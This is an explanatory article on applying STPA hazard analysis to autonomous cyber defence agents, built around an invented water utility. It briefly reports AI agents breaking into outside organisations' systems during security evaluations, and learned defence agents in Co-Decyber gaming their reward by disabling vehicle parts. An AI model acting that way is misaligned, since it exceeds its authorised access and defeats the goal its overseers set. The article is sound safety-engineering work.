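# Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to autonomous cyber defence

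## STPA and autonomous cyber defence: the background

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out, before any accident, how a system could cause one. They identify the circumstances in which giving or withholding a command leads to harm. According to *STPA Guide* (Berger, 2024), Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published the method in the early 2010s. Industry has applied it mostly to physical safety. Autonomous cyber defence uses software to choose and carry out responses to cyber attacks without a human approving each one. This software protects a network by giving commands to the machines on it, so engineers can also use STPA to identify when giving or withholding those commands would lead to harm.

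In this invented example, the operators of a water utility monitor tank levels, pressures and alarms at the treatment plant from one computer. A defence agent, the AI system that chooses the defensive actions, follows a simple rule. When malicious code runs on a computer, the agent isolates that computer, meaning it cuts it off from the network to contain the attack. One night an operator opens an infected file. The agent detects the code and isolates the computer within seconds. The attack goes no further, but the plant's readings no longer reach the operators' screen. The pumps keep running at their last settings, and a tank slowly empties without anyone in the control room being able to see it.

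No component failed. The detector correctly identified the infection, the rule ran as written and the isolation command worked. The harm came from isolating the one computer the operators depended on when they had no other view of the plant.

### Accidents without a broken part

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which attributes accidents to inadequate control and not only to broken parts. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates this with the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the devices worked as their maker intended and disabled all the rental cars. The ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived.

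The ferry problem also occurs in network defence. In the configuration notes for its security product Defender, Microsoft warns customers about scripts that regularly check that every current employee has a working account. If Defender disables a stolen account during an attack, such a script may undo the defence by switching the account back on while the attacker is still there, even though both programs are working as intended.

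Older methods of hazard analysis look for failures. Failure mode and effects analysis asks how each component could fail and what would follow, while fault tree analysis begins with the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could produce it, often with a probability for each. Leveson and Thomas object that this treats failures as random events in separable parts, an assumption that software and people do not satisfy. In *An STPA Primer*, Leveson (2013) points out that software can be perfectly reliable and meet its requirements, yet still be unsafe because the requirements were wrong. She grants that the older methods worked well for the simpler electromechanical systems of the 1960s, and STAMP still includes component failure among the causes of accidents. A fault tree for the water utility would usefully list crashed servers, dead sensors and perhaps false alarms.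 A careful analyst could add "correct isolation of the operators' computer", but a search for failures gives her no reason to think of it.

### The four steps, on a train door

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify the unsafe control actions, and identify the loss scenarios. The automatic train door used as an example in *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* is simple enough to illustrate all four steps.

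Defining the purpose of the analysis means deciding what it should prevent. A *loss* is an outcome the stakeholders will not accept, such as an injured passenger. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. An open door on a moving train is a hazard even if the carriage is empty, because on another day someone will be leaning there. A *system-level safety constraint* is a condition the whole system must meet to prevent the hazard. In this example, the constraint is that the doors stay closed while the train moves.

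The control structure is a diagram of who commands what. A *controller* is anyone or anything that gives commands, here the small computer that runs the door. The *controlled process* is what those commands act on, here the door and its motor. The commands themselves, such as "open" and "close", are *control actions*. *Feedback* is information about the controlled process that returns to the controller, such as a signal that the door has fully shut. The *process model* holds the controller's assumptions about the state of the controlled process and anything else relevant to the command, above all whether the train is moving. In the published example, the train's motion has three possible values: stopped, moving and unknown. Designers easily forget "unknown", and then nobody has decided what the door should do when the signal drops out.

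Once the drawing is done, the analyst examines each command in turn. An *unsafe control action* (UCA) is a control action that, given or withheld in a stated context, leads to a hazard. An example is "The door controller gives the open command while the train is moving." Withholding the same command can also be unsafe, as when the train has stopped and the carriage is on fire. That case would require the analyst to go back and add people being unable to leave the train in an emergency to the list of hazards. The context must be stated because, as Leveson and Thomas remark, engineers would never build in a command that was unsafe in every context.

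The last step produces *loss scenarios*, which describe what could cause an unsafe control action or the faulty execution of a safe one. For example, if the wheels lock on wet rails and the train slides, the wheel sensor correctly reports that the wheels are not turning, the process model changes to "stopped", and the controller opens the door at speed. In another scenario, the controller commands "close" but a trapped strap holds the door ajar. A scenario much like the first probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) draws a lander's crash as a control loop in which vibration from the unfolding legs produced a touchdown signal, the process model changed to "on the ground", and the computer disabled the thrusters in mid-air.

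Engineers then write *controller constraints*, each of which is a rule that one controller must follow to avoid one unsafe control action. In the door example, the controller must not give the open command while the train is moving.

The water utility has the same loop. The defence agent is a controller, the computers on the network are its controlled process, isolation is a control action, and alerts and logs are the feedback. Isolating the operators' computer while they have no other view of the plant is one unsafe control action.

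### Three kinds of decision-maker

People in the field use "autonomous cyber defence" to mean different things. *Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2023), a joint report by the Alan Turing Institute and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that researchers had worked far more on detecting attacks autonomously than on acting against them autonomously. It proposed a demanding definition: systems that "independently compose and implement safe, proportionate and effective courses of action" inside the organisation's own network, while people design, coach and audit them. A hazard analyst cannot include "safe" in the definition, because she has to find out whether the actions are safe.

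The oldest kind of decision-maker is a fixed response rule, or a sequence of them, called a playbook. Firewalls block traffic on their own, and orchestration tools have run playbooks for years, as Sasha Slankamenac of the software company Dariel notes in IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act if limits* (2026). Anyone can read a rule before it runs, but the rule can fail in situations its author did not think of, such as the control room at night.

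In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error instead of following rules a person has written. It tries actions in a simulated network and receives numerical rewards or penalties, such as a penalty for each machine the attacker controls or each service the defence interrupts. It gradually settles on a policy, a mapping from observations to actions. Agents perform poorly early in training. *Ask the Expert* (2026) describes untrained agents that badly degrade service for normal users, and *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports the same instability. Developers can confine this phase to a simulator, but the finished policy still reflects the simulator's simplifications. *COHORT* (2026) calls learned policies opaque and hard to transfer between environments, and *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale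 Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (2026) reports the criticism that many training environments are too abstract to represent real operations. For example, an agent trained on a network of interchangeable office computers learns the same penalty for isolating any machine, and would have no basis for applying a higher one in a control room.

Language-model agents do not need this practice on a simulated network. A general model trained on text reads the alerts and logs and calls tools, such as functions that search the logs or isolate a computer, using each result to choose the next call. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) proposes such an agent for incident response from end to end. Most current writing about "agentic" AI refers to these systems, although autonomy in cyberspace is a wider subject, as Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues observe in *The Cyber Defense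 Review*. According to *COHORT*, language-model agents explain their actions and adapt to new networks better than learned policies do. *Ask the Expert* warns that using a language model during live operation adds delay and creates "dangerous trust-boundary risks", since some of the text it processes may come from the attacker. The paper proposes taking the model's advice only during training, then deploying a small, fast policy without the model.

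The choice among these techniques matters mainly in the last step of STPA. A command that cuts off the operators' only view of the plant is equally unsafe whether it comes from a playbook, a learned policy or a language model, but the causes and remedies differ in each case.

### What runs on real networks in late 2026

The 2023 report found that nobody had yet deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally, but that finding was about broad agents with many possible actions. Narrower automation was already on the market. Microsoft introduced the first parts of its "automatic attack disruption" in November 2022, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023). This section defines autonomous cyber defence as software that responds without a human approving each action, and by that definition it is now an ordinary commercial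 product.

Microsoft's attack disruption shows how much deployed systems can do. It correlates signals from devices, email and user accounts into one incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and then blocks or disables them. It fits none of the three kinds neatly, because it recognises attacks with learned models but takes its actions from a short fixed list. Microsoft's documentation lists graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models among its detectors. Disabling accounts in Microsoft's own identity services is generally available. Full device isolation, announced in May 2026, is still in preview and so far covers only workstations.

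Language-model agents have a more modest job in most security teams. They gather evidence, group related alerts and close obvious false alarms. Slankamenac considers only narrow containment steps, such as isolating a single laptop, ready to run without approval. Sophos, a security company that manages detection and response for more than 60,000 customers, describes a similar division of work in PCQuest's *Agentic AI in cybersecurity*, with humans reviewing anything that could affect essential systems. Both accounts are impressions from vendors or consultants rather than surveys.

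Reinforcement-learning responders are still mostly in the laboratory. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested theirs in a virtualised network with an automated attacker and simulated users. The agents had to keep the attacker off the machines while reducing availability as little as possible. The learned agents defended better overall than a hand-written policy and came closest to the human operators. This trial was more realistic than most, though a network with simulated users is still very different from a treatment plant. The Record reported on the UK's proposed national Cyber Shield, which would use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. In September 2026, ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* still described it as planned.

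### Why the defender is a source of hazard

A defence agent needs power over the machines it protects. To disable an account, Defender's sensor acts by default as LocalSystem, an account with nearly unlimited rights, on the domain controller, the server that decides who may log in across the organisation. A mistaken command from there reaches anyone in the organisation. An attacker may also try to provoke such commands: CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) relays a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training body, that under certain conditions an attacker could use the new function to disable every user account. (STPA-Sec, the use of STPA for security, counts deliberate attack among the causes.)

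Autonomous agents are used in cyber defence because they act quickly, but that speed removes the chance for a person to object. Microsoft reports that in an incident at the direct-selling company QNET, the software finished isolating a computer 128 seconds after the first alert. It took 102 seconds to decide and 26 to carry out the decision, without any action by an analyst. This is a single success chosen by the vendor, so it doesn't show how often isolation does harm, but it does show how little time a person would have had to intervene. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises guidance in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its partners abroad warn about AI agents in general having excessively broad access and acting faster than humans can review. Requiring approval for every step, however, would bring back the delay that lets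 attacks spread.

Microsoft's main reassurance is that its detectors have a precision of 99% or higher, so at most about one containment in a hundred should hit something harmless. It adds that the customer's security team can undo any automatic action. Slankamenac similarly suggests automating actions according to their consequences, and counts isolating a single endpoint among the limited, easily undone ones. This is sensible for an office laptop. But precision only measures whether detections are right, and the detection at the water utility was right. The affected machine was also a single endpoint, but other people relied on it for something the defence agent had no information about, and releasing the isolation an hour later would not refill the tank.

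Customers can exclude particular machines from automatic containment, but Microsoft advises against this because it weakens the defence. The advice has some merit even in a control room, because an infected computer that stays connected to the plant may let the attacker drain the tank himself. A rule that the agent must never isolate that computer would therefore replace one hazard with another.

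## Setting the boundary, the losses and the hazards

Before deciding whether the agent may isolate the control-room computer, the utility has to write down what it has and what it must not lose. The site and its figures are fictional. It has 300 office computers and a login server that controls access to them. Operators watch and run the treatment plant from one operator workstation, the control-room computer, which has no backup. A data server holds customer records, past plant readings, security logs and the copies staff would use to rebuild a damaged machine. Six industrial controllers, small computers wired directly to the equipment, run the pumps and dose the water with chlorine. They are also controllers in the STPA sense because they give commands to pumps and valves.

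There are 309 machines in total. For 300 of them, isolation usually means that one employee loses an afternoon's work, so the analysis is being done because of the other nine.

### Losses, starting from the mission

Leveson and Thomas have the analyst list the stakeholders, ask what each of them values, and restate each answer as a loss. At a water utility, the stakeholders include the security team, the plant's operators, the customers, the health regulator and the organisations whose networks connect to the utility's own. An analyst who asked only the security team might end up with a list of infected machines and stolen passwords.

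Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2017), in *A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements*, begin with the mission. In a session called the War Room, an analyst brings together the people who design, operate and command a system, and they agree on a sentence that states the task and its larger purpose. The analyst asks which outcomes would be unacceptable, and then what each person would do if the system lost some function halfway through the job. Carter and colleagues tried this on a small reconnaissance drone with two commanders, two designers and one analyst. The top-ranked unacceptable outcome was the loss of resources elsewhere because the drone's information was missing or wrong. Losing the drone itself mattered because of the classified material on board and the damage that might follow. An engineer focused on protecting the drone as equipment could easily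 have reversed that order.

The utility's mission statement might read, "The mission is to supply safe drinking water without interruption, which supports the town's homes, hospital and fire service." The defence agent also needs one, such as "The mission is to contain attacks on the utility's network, so that the utility can go on supplying water." This wording makes containment a means of protecting the water supply, and an infected computer matters for what it might do to the water, the data or somebody else. The analyst can then ask an operator what she would do if her screen went dark at three in the morning. If she says she would ring the IT department and wait, the analyst has learned that the workstation has no backup.

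In *MISSION AWARE*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) see the main benefit as learning from stakeholders which outcomes are unacceptable, instead of having an analyst assume them. That is plausible, but a drone exercise with five people cannot show that the method finds losses an experienced analyst would miss.

The utility's stakeholders settle on four losses:

- L-1: injury or illness
- L-2: interrupted water supply
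- L-3: disclosed or corrupted data
- L-4: damage to other organisations' systems

These losses leave out components and causes, as Leveson and Thomas advise. "Ransomware on the data server" would be a cause, and listing it as a loss would focus attention on one server and one kind of attack. L-1 covers chlorine doses that are too low to kill germs or high enough to cause harm.

L-3 is on the list although the mission sentence does not mention data. Carter and colleagues would let a defender ignore a vulnerability that has no effect on the mission, and disclosing customers' bank details leaves the water drinkable. But the customers would still find the disclosure unacceptable, and that is enough to make it a loss under the definition. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) repeats a criticism that the original STPA-Sec did not consider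 security problems that are not also safety problems. The definition of a loss does not exclude such problems, but an analyst who thinks only about the plant will miss them.

L-4 has a precedent in spaceflight. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson's book on STAMP, reproduces a list of losses for a probe to an icy moon, which includes an incident that makes another mission fail, for example because the probe overuses shared antennas. The book also shows why an analyst might rank losses. For a robot that services the Space Shuttle's heat tiles, losing the shuttle and its crew ranks highest. Damage to the robot is in the lowest group, based on a written assumption that the tiles can be serviced another way. The utility likewise puts L-1 first. It leaves the loss of the defence agent off the list, based on a written assumption that its staff can defend the network by hand, though more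 slowly. If the utility later lets those staff go, it will have to revise the list.

### Where the system ends

Hazards are states of the system, so the analyst has to decide what the system includes. *Engineering a Safer World* says the analyst can draw the boundary anywhere, but recommends including whatever the designers have some control over. The operators of a chemical plant can prevent a toxic release but cannot control the wind that carries it towards a town, so the wind is outside the system. By the same reasoning, the utility's system includes the 309 machines, the pumps and tanks, the defence agent, the operators and the security staff. The weather, the town's demand for water and other organisations' networks are outside it.

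A security vendor might draw a narrower boundary around only the agent and the computers. The analysis would then exclude the tank, and so miss why the workstation matters more than an office laptop. Leveson gives the example of an automatic train door. An analyst who studied the door alone would find the hazard of it closing on somebody, but not the hazards of it trapping people in a fire or opening between stations.

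Deciding whether the attacker belongs inside the boundary is harder. He gives commands to some of the utility's machines, so an analyst could include him as another controller. The diagram would then show him and the agent competing for control of the same computer, and perhaps feeding each other false information. But an analyst writes constraints for what lies inside the boundary, and a constraint on the attacker is useless because nobody can make him obey it. The analyst would also have to guess his aims and skill to predict his commands.

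If the attacker is outside the system boundary, he is part of the worst-case conditions. The analyst assumes that a capable attacker will try, and asks which states of the network would let him do harm. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) base STPA-Sec on this shift of attention from the threat to the structure that allowed the system to become vulnerable. However, a worst-case assumption does not show which attacks are likely, so a utility with a small budget still needs ordinary threat intelligence to decide what to prepare for first.

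For the water utility, it is better to place the attacker outside the system boundary and keep every machine or account he has taken over inside it. Leveson similarly treats a mountain as part of an aircraft's environment and flying too close to it as a hazard. Someone probing the network from abroad is part of the environment, but his control of the login server is a state of the utility's own system. A malicious employee is inside the boundary, like other staff, because the utility hires him and controls his access.

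The system boundary also differs from the agent's authorised boundary, which covers the machines and accounts the utility permits the agent to act on. The utility could count the six industrial controllers as part of the system and still forbid the agent to touch them. The difference matters because an agent may be able to reach more than it has permission to use. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI systems, draws the system boundary around the parts over which designers, developers, engineers or automated agents could have some control. If a password left over from an old project gave the agent access to a supplier's network, that definition, read literally, would bring the network into the utility's system. It is better to leave the network outside the system and treat any action the agent takes there as a hazard.

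### Telling a hazard from a cause

Leveson and Thomas set three tests for a hazard, the first two taken from its definition. It must be a state of the system, which excludes the surroundings and faults in single components. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It must also be something to prevent, which excludes states the system needs to be in to do its work. They warn against words such as "unsafe", which make the definition circular, and suggest that a list of more than about seven to ten hazards contains unnecessary detail.

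"Malware exists" describes conditions outside the system boundary, which the utility cannot change. Rewording it as "malware is on an office computer" brings it inside the boundary but makes it a possible cause of the hazard, not the hazard itself. An attacker could also take control of the computer with a stolen password. The hazard the utility has to prevent is an attacker controlling the computer, however they gained control.

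"The agent fails" is unsuitable as a hazard because it describes a component and leaves out the night the tank emptied, when the agent worked as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) raises the same possibility of a hazard without a failure for AI systems in general. A failure can also occur without a hazard. If the agent crashes when there is no attack, every machine keeps working and stays under the utility's control. If an attack begins before anyone restarts the agent, the crash becomes one cause of a hazard, and the analyst will cover it in the loss scenarios.

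"The agent can disconnect any computer" is not a hazard, even though it describes the system and could lead to a loss. Leveson and Thomas reject "aircraft in flight" as a hazard because an aircraft has to fly, and a defence agent likewise has to be able to disconnect computers. The utility may later decide to narrow that power, but the agent needs some of it to do its job.

Compare "an essential machine or account is cut off from those who need it". This describes the network without blaming the agent, a tired technician or a severed cable. On a hot evening with a low tank it leads to a loss, and the utility can do its normal work without ever being in that state. It becomes the first of five hazards, each with the losses it can lead to in brackets:

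- H-1: an essential machine or account is cut off from those who need it [L-1, L-2]
- H-2: an attacker keeps control of a machine or account [L-1, L-2, L-3, L-4]
- H-3: operators cannot see or override the plant or the agent [L-1, L-2]
- H-4: the agent acts outside its authorised boundary [L-1, L-2, L-4]
- H-5: data needed for recovery or investigation is destroyed [L-2, L-3]

The word "essential" in H-1 requires the utility to keep a list of what is essential. The list includes the workstation, the operators' accounts and the login server, without which nobody can log in, including the people who would repair it.

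H-2 includes the word "keeps" because the agent usually starts work after somebody has broken in. If the hazard were "an attacker gains access", it would already have occurred whenever the agent had work to do. The attacker's control can lead to all four losses: they may change the chlorine dose, stop the pumps, copy the customer records or use the utility's network to attack a neighbour.

Isolating the workstation causes both H-1 and H-3, but the operators can also lose sight of the plant's state while every machine is connected, for instance when the screen keeps showing old readings. The override matters separately because an operator may see that the agent has isolated the wrong computer and still be unable to make it undo the command. Baumgart and Punnekkat's *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* analyses driverless vehicles in a quarry and similarly lists an insufficient ability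 to slow, stop and immobilise them as a hazard in its own right.

H-4 does not strictly follow the rule against naming components. A stricter wording would be "the utility's systems act on machines they have no authority over", but the shorter version is clearer, and Leveson does not apply the rule strictly either. In her book, she accepts "Poor engineering and management decision making leading to a loss" as the hazard for a new NASA management structure, and for air traffic control she lists an aircraft entering restricted airspace without authorisation, which is close to H-4. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during security evaluations. H-4 leads to L-4 when the agent acts on someone else's network, and to L-1 and L-2 if it acts on plant equipment that the utility has put off limits.

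A well-intentioned action can easily cause H-5. Wiping an infected computer, for example, gets it back into service quickly but removes the traces that would have shown how the attacker got in. If that computer held the only copy of the plant's settings, the supply may stay off longer.

The utility buys the agent to prevent H-2, but the agent's own commands can cause each of the other four hazards. Aviation faced the same problem with TCAS, which warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them how to avoid it. Its designers considered the hazards it might introduce, including interference with safety-related instructions from air traffic control. They also wrote a constraint that TCAS must not cause or contribute to a near collision that would not have occurred without it. Naming a hazard lets designers work on it but does not guarantee that they will prevent it. In July 2002 two aircraft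 collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS and the controller on the ground gave the pilots conflicting instructions. Leveson attributes the accident partly to a failure to settle who was responsible for keeping the aircraft apart.

No procedure can prove that the five hazards are the right ones. *Engineering a Safer World* acknowledges that no tool exists for identifying hazards and that the result depends on expertise and judgement. Leveson's only standard is that the stakeholders agree on what they want to avoid, so it matters who took part. Without a plant operator, H-3 might well have been missing. Baumgart and Punnekkat expect the list to grow as the analysts learn more about the product, and the utility should expect the same.

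### From hazards to constraints

The analyst inverts the hazard to get a system-level safety constraint. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the most advanced AI systems, does this for eight hazards and describes the step as straightforward. Leveson and Thomas add a second form of constraint for when prevention fails, and the utility writes both. The second form requires someone or something to detect the hazard if it occurs and limit the loss.

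| Constraint | To prevent the hazard | If the hazard occurs |
|---|---|---|
| SC-1 [H-1] | Essential machines and accounts must stay available to those who need them. | The utility must detect the cut-off and limit its effects before the water supply or its quality suffers. |
| SC-2 [H-2] | No attacker may keep control of a machine or account. | The utility must detect the attacker's control and limit what he can reach with it. |
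| SC-3 [H-3] | Operators must be able to see and override the plant and the agent. | Operators must learn at once that they have lost sight or control, and the utility must limit what the plant and the agent can do meanwhile. |
| SC-4 [H-4] | The agent must act only inside its authorised boundary. | The utility must detect the action, stop it and limit the damage to whoever owns the affected system. |
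| SC-5 [H-5] | Data needed for recovery or investigation must survive both the attack and the response to it. | The utility must detect the destruction and preserve what remains. |

The table leaves out solutions such as a second workstation or an approval button, because Leveson and Thomas think specifying solutions at this stage is premature and can hide better ones. They also write "TBD" where engineers do not yet know a limit. For SC-1, the unknown limit is how long the operators can be without the workstation, which depends on how fast the tank empties at peak demand. The security team cannot supply this number, so it has to come from the people who run the plant.

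The right-hand column also introduces resilience. In *An Ontological Metamodel for Cyber-Physical System Safety, Security, and Resilience Coengineering*, Bakirtzis, Sherburne and colleagues (2020) describe resilience as a system's ability to keep operating after something goes wrong, even in a degraded form. They object to security measures that engineers choose without regard to safety losses. Isolating the workstation without considering the tank would be one such measure.

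SC-1 and SC-2 conflict on the night the operator opens the infected file. SC-2 requires the utility to end the attacker's control of the workstation, and the fastest way to do that is to isolate it, but SC-1 requires the workstation to stay available to the operators. Ranking the losses does not resolve the conflict, because H-1 and H-2 can both lead to L-1.

Leveson's constraints for train doors conflict in the same way. One allows the doors to open only when the train has stopped at a platform, and another requires a way to open them wherever the train has stopped so that passengers can escape. She wants designers to find such conflicts while they can still change the design.

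The utility's two constraints conflict at the workstation and the login server, because there is only one of each. On an ordinary office computer the agent can satisfy both, since nobody's safety depends on that machine. The constraints that apply once a hazard has occurred allow some flexibility. A short isolation may be tolerable if the utility ends it before the tank runs low, as may a short delay if the attacker cannot reach the pumps in the meantime. The utility will decide how much of either to accept later, when it writes the rules for each controller.

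## Modelling who controls what, and on what information

SC-1 and SC-2 conflict because the plant's operators run the pumps from a workstation that the defence agent treats as one more machine to protect. The control structure shows the operators and the agent on one diagram, with each controller above whatever it commands. Arrows pointing down are control actions, and arrows pointing up are feedback.

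The analyst starts with a few boxes and adds detail only where it helps her reason about a hazard. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, note that analysts with different perspectives may draw the same system differently, and that the drawing strongly affects the results. The utility's analyst should therefore show her drawing to both the operators and the security team, since either group may spot an arrow for a connection that doesn't exist in the real system.

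### From the regulator to the pumps

The invented utility has two networks with a firewall between them. The plant network contains the workstation and the six industrial controllers, and the office network contains the office computers, the login server and the data server. The agent runs on the data server, which also stores the security logs it reads. It sends commands to the security software on each computer, the switches and firewall that direct traffic, the account controls on the login server, and a program that reinstalls computers.

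| Controller → what it controls | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulator → management | Enforce water-quality rules | Rules, inspections, orders | Test results, incident reports | Whether the utility's water is safe |
| Management → security team and plant operators | Set priorities between the two teams | Policies, budgets, the list of essential machines | Reports from both teams | What each team can cope with |
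| Security team → agent | Decide what the agent may do | Permissions, settings, overrides | The agent's log and notifications | What the agent is doing and why |
| Supplier → agent | Keep the agent current | Software updates, retrained models | Fault reports, usage data | How the agent behaves at the utility |
| Agent → tools | Contain attacks | CA-1 to CA-5 | Alerts, logs, replies from the tools | Which machines are compromised, connected and essential |
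| Tools → computers and network | Carry out the agent's commands | Changes to ports, traffic rules, accounts and software | Whether each change took effect | Current settings |
| Plant operators → industrial controllers | Keep safe water flowing | Targets for pumps and chlorine, sent from the workstation | Levels, pressures and alarms, shown on the workstation | State of the plant |
| Industrial controllers → pumps and valves | Meet the operators' targets | Start, stop, open, close | Sensor readings | Current levels and flows |

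The rows for the agent and the operators together explain why the tank emptied that night. The agent gets no feedback about tank levels, and the operators' commands and feedback both pass through a machine the agent can isolate. The operators also can't command the agent directly. If it isolates the wrong computer, they have to telephone the security team and ask someone there to override the agent, which is a weak defence against H-3, especially at night.

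The supplier's updates can change how the agent responds to the same alert, so the security team's process model of the agent may suddenly go out of date without anyone at the utility changing anything. Diemert and Weber provide for "higher-order" controllers of this sort, which might, for example, change the goals of the software that adapts a system. The supplier is easy to leave out because it is another company. Its own network stays outside the system boundary, but the update channel belongs on the diagram.

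The people on the diagram also have process models, which become less accurate during an attack. In *A Human Factors-Cyber-Safety Framework for Risk and Requirements in Critical Infrastructure*, Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues (2026) follow an operator who receives security alerts and plant alarms together, in the same format, and has to decide whether she is seeing a fault or an intrusion. In their model, workload and time pressure rise during an attack, the operator's awareness of the situation falls, and unsafe control actions become more frequent. They recommend describing how each person performs in normal, degraded and prolonged degraded operation, instead of assuming steady performance. Their evidence is one illustrative scenario, so the size of the effect at a real plant is unknown. If they are right, the security team will supervise the agent least well during the attacks the utility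 bought it to handle.

### The agent's five commands

The utility gives its agent five control actions:

- CA-1: isolate a computer
- CA-2: block traffic between the office and plant networks
- CA-3: disable an account
- CA-4: rebuild a computer from a clean image
- CA-5: restore a connection

A clean image is a copy of a computer's software saved before any infection, and the utility keeps its images on the data server. CA-5 undoes CA-1 and CA-2. No action on the list re-enables an account, so the security team has to do that by hand. Data that CA-4 has overwritten can't be recovered by any action on the list.

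These short names leave out details the analyst needs, which OpenC2, the standard command language for cyber defence, helps to fill in. OASIS's *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) Language Specification Version 1.0* (2019) defines a language for one machine to command another, regardless of product or manufacturer. A command pairs an action with a target, for example "deny" with a particular file. OASIS's 2024 draft of version 2.0 describes optional arguments for a start time, stop time or duration. The recipient's response contains at least a status code for the result. According to the OASIS committee's page, *Open Command and Control (OpenC2) TC*, committee members are also adapting the language to endpoint security tools, which could carry out CA-1, and to packet filters, which could carry out CA-2.

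"Isolate the workstation" and "isolate the workstation for ten minutes" are different control actions, and the duration can make a large difference to safety. If the tool times the ten minutes itself, the isolation ends even when the agent can no longer reach the tool. The utility could choose the duration once the operators supply the time limit missing from SC-1. However, the attacker's code may still be running when the workstation reconnects.

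OpenC2 assumes that something else has already detected the event, decided to act and established that the action is warranted. If that assumption is false, a valid OpenC2 command from an authorised sender can still empty the tank. Analysts use STPA to examine such cases.

The language also lets a sender request an effect and leave the recipient to decide how to achieve it. A recipient that makes such decisions is a controller, and the analyst has to draw it with its own process model. If the agent asks the firewall to stop an attack and the firewall blocks every connection to the plant network, the agent has caused CA-2 without choosing it.

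### Inside two published designs

The table shows the utility's agent as a single box, but its designers have to divide the work inside it. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) describes a NATO research group's design for vehicles, ships and drones whose communications an enemy may jam. The agent has five core functions. Sensing collects observations, such as a change to a file. World State Identification uses them to infer the state of the system, which the agent can seldom observe fully or accurately. Planning proposes actions, Action Selection chooses among them and Action Execution carries them out.

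On an STPA diagram, Sensing receives the feedback. World State Identification maintains the process model, together with stored data on the current state, its history, how the system tends to change and the agent's goals. Planning and Action Selection make the decision, and Action Execution issues the control action. The NATO group also separates monitoring whether an action ran from monitoring its effect. A status code shows only whether the action ran. For example, a firewall may correctly report that it has applied a rule while the attacker's traffic takes another route.

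The NATO design includes a remote controller, human or automated, that can direct the agent when communications permit. This controller has the same role as the security team in the utility's diagram, but may lose contact with the agent for long periods. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent may break a friendly computer or delete important data, and weigh this against the death or destruction an enemy could cause. They allow destructive actions only on the computer where the agent runs. A water utility could use the same architecture but would have to reassess the risk, because its agent could do more damage than many of the intruders it faces.

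ARCD (Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence) was a four-year research programme for the UK's Ministry of Defence, due to end in March 2025. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* describes a chain of perception, comprehension, prediction, decision and defence. The first three build the process model, and the last two choose and carry out the control action. A software layer called ARCHON connects the agents to their environment through a standard set of sensor inputs. It belongs on the feedback path, where a single fault could give false information to every agent that uses it. Another ARCD tool uses traffic patterns to classify network addresses as critical or not. It could help the utility update its list of essential machines, though traffic alone would not show that the workstation has no backup.

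Co-Decyber, one of the programme's designs, protects a simulated military convoy. It attaches small learned agents to separate parts of each vehicle, such as its navigation (Cheah, Stone and colleagues, *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*). One kind of agent disables or enables a network port, which corresponds to CA-1 and CA-5. The others block messages, cut power or reset the navigation system. Where a part has several agents, another agent above them chooses between their actions.

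These agents do not explicitly calculate the state of the vehicle. Their estimate of it is implicit in the learned policy, so an analyst cannot directly see the estimate behind an action. The analyst can still examine an agent's inputs, which limit what it can respond to. Cheah and colleagues gave the isolating agents an additional input showing which parts were currently isolated. This allowed the agents to learn rules such as isolating a GPS unit if the detector reports an attack on it and it is still connected.

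Co-Decyber also shows how a supplier controls a learned agent. The developers awarded five points for each vehicle that arrived on time with its cargo, and nothing for keeping equipment running. All the agents soon learned to disable parts of the vehicle at the start, before any attack could take place. Cheah and colleagues adjusted the training, and they plan to reward availability as well. If the utility's agent learns in this way, the choice of rewards is one of the supplier's control actions, even though nobody at the utility sees it as a command.

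### The process model as a belief

The utility's agent cannot observe directly which machines an attacker controls. It has alerts and logs, which are incomplete. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, treats intrusion response as a control problem and represents this uncertainty as a belief, meaning a list of probabilities with one for each possible state of the network. After a command and a new observation, Bayes' rule gives the updated belief:

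$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

- *s* is a possible state before the command and *s′* a possible state after it. Each state specifies, for every machine, whether an attacker controls it.
- *a* is the agent's latest command, which may be to do nothing, and *o* is what the agent observes afterwards.
- *b(s)* is the old probability of state *s*, and *b′(s′)* is the new probability of state *s′*.
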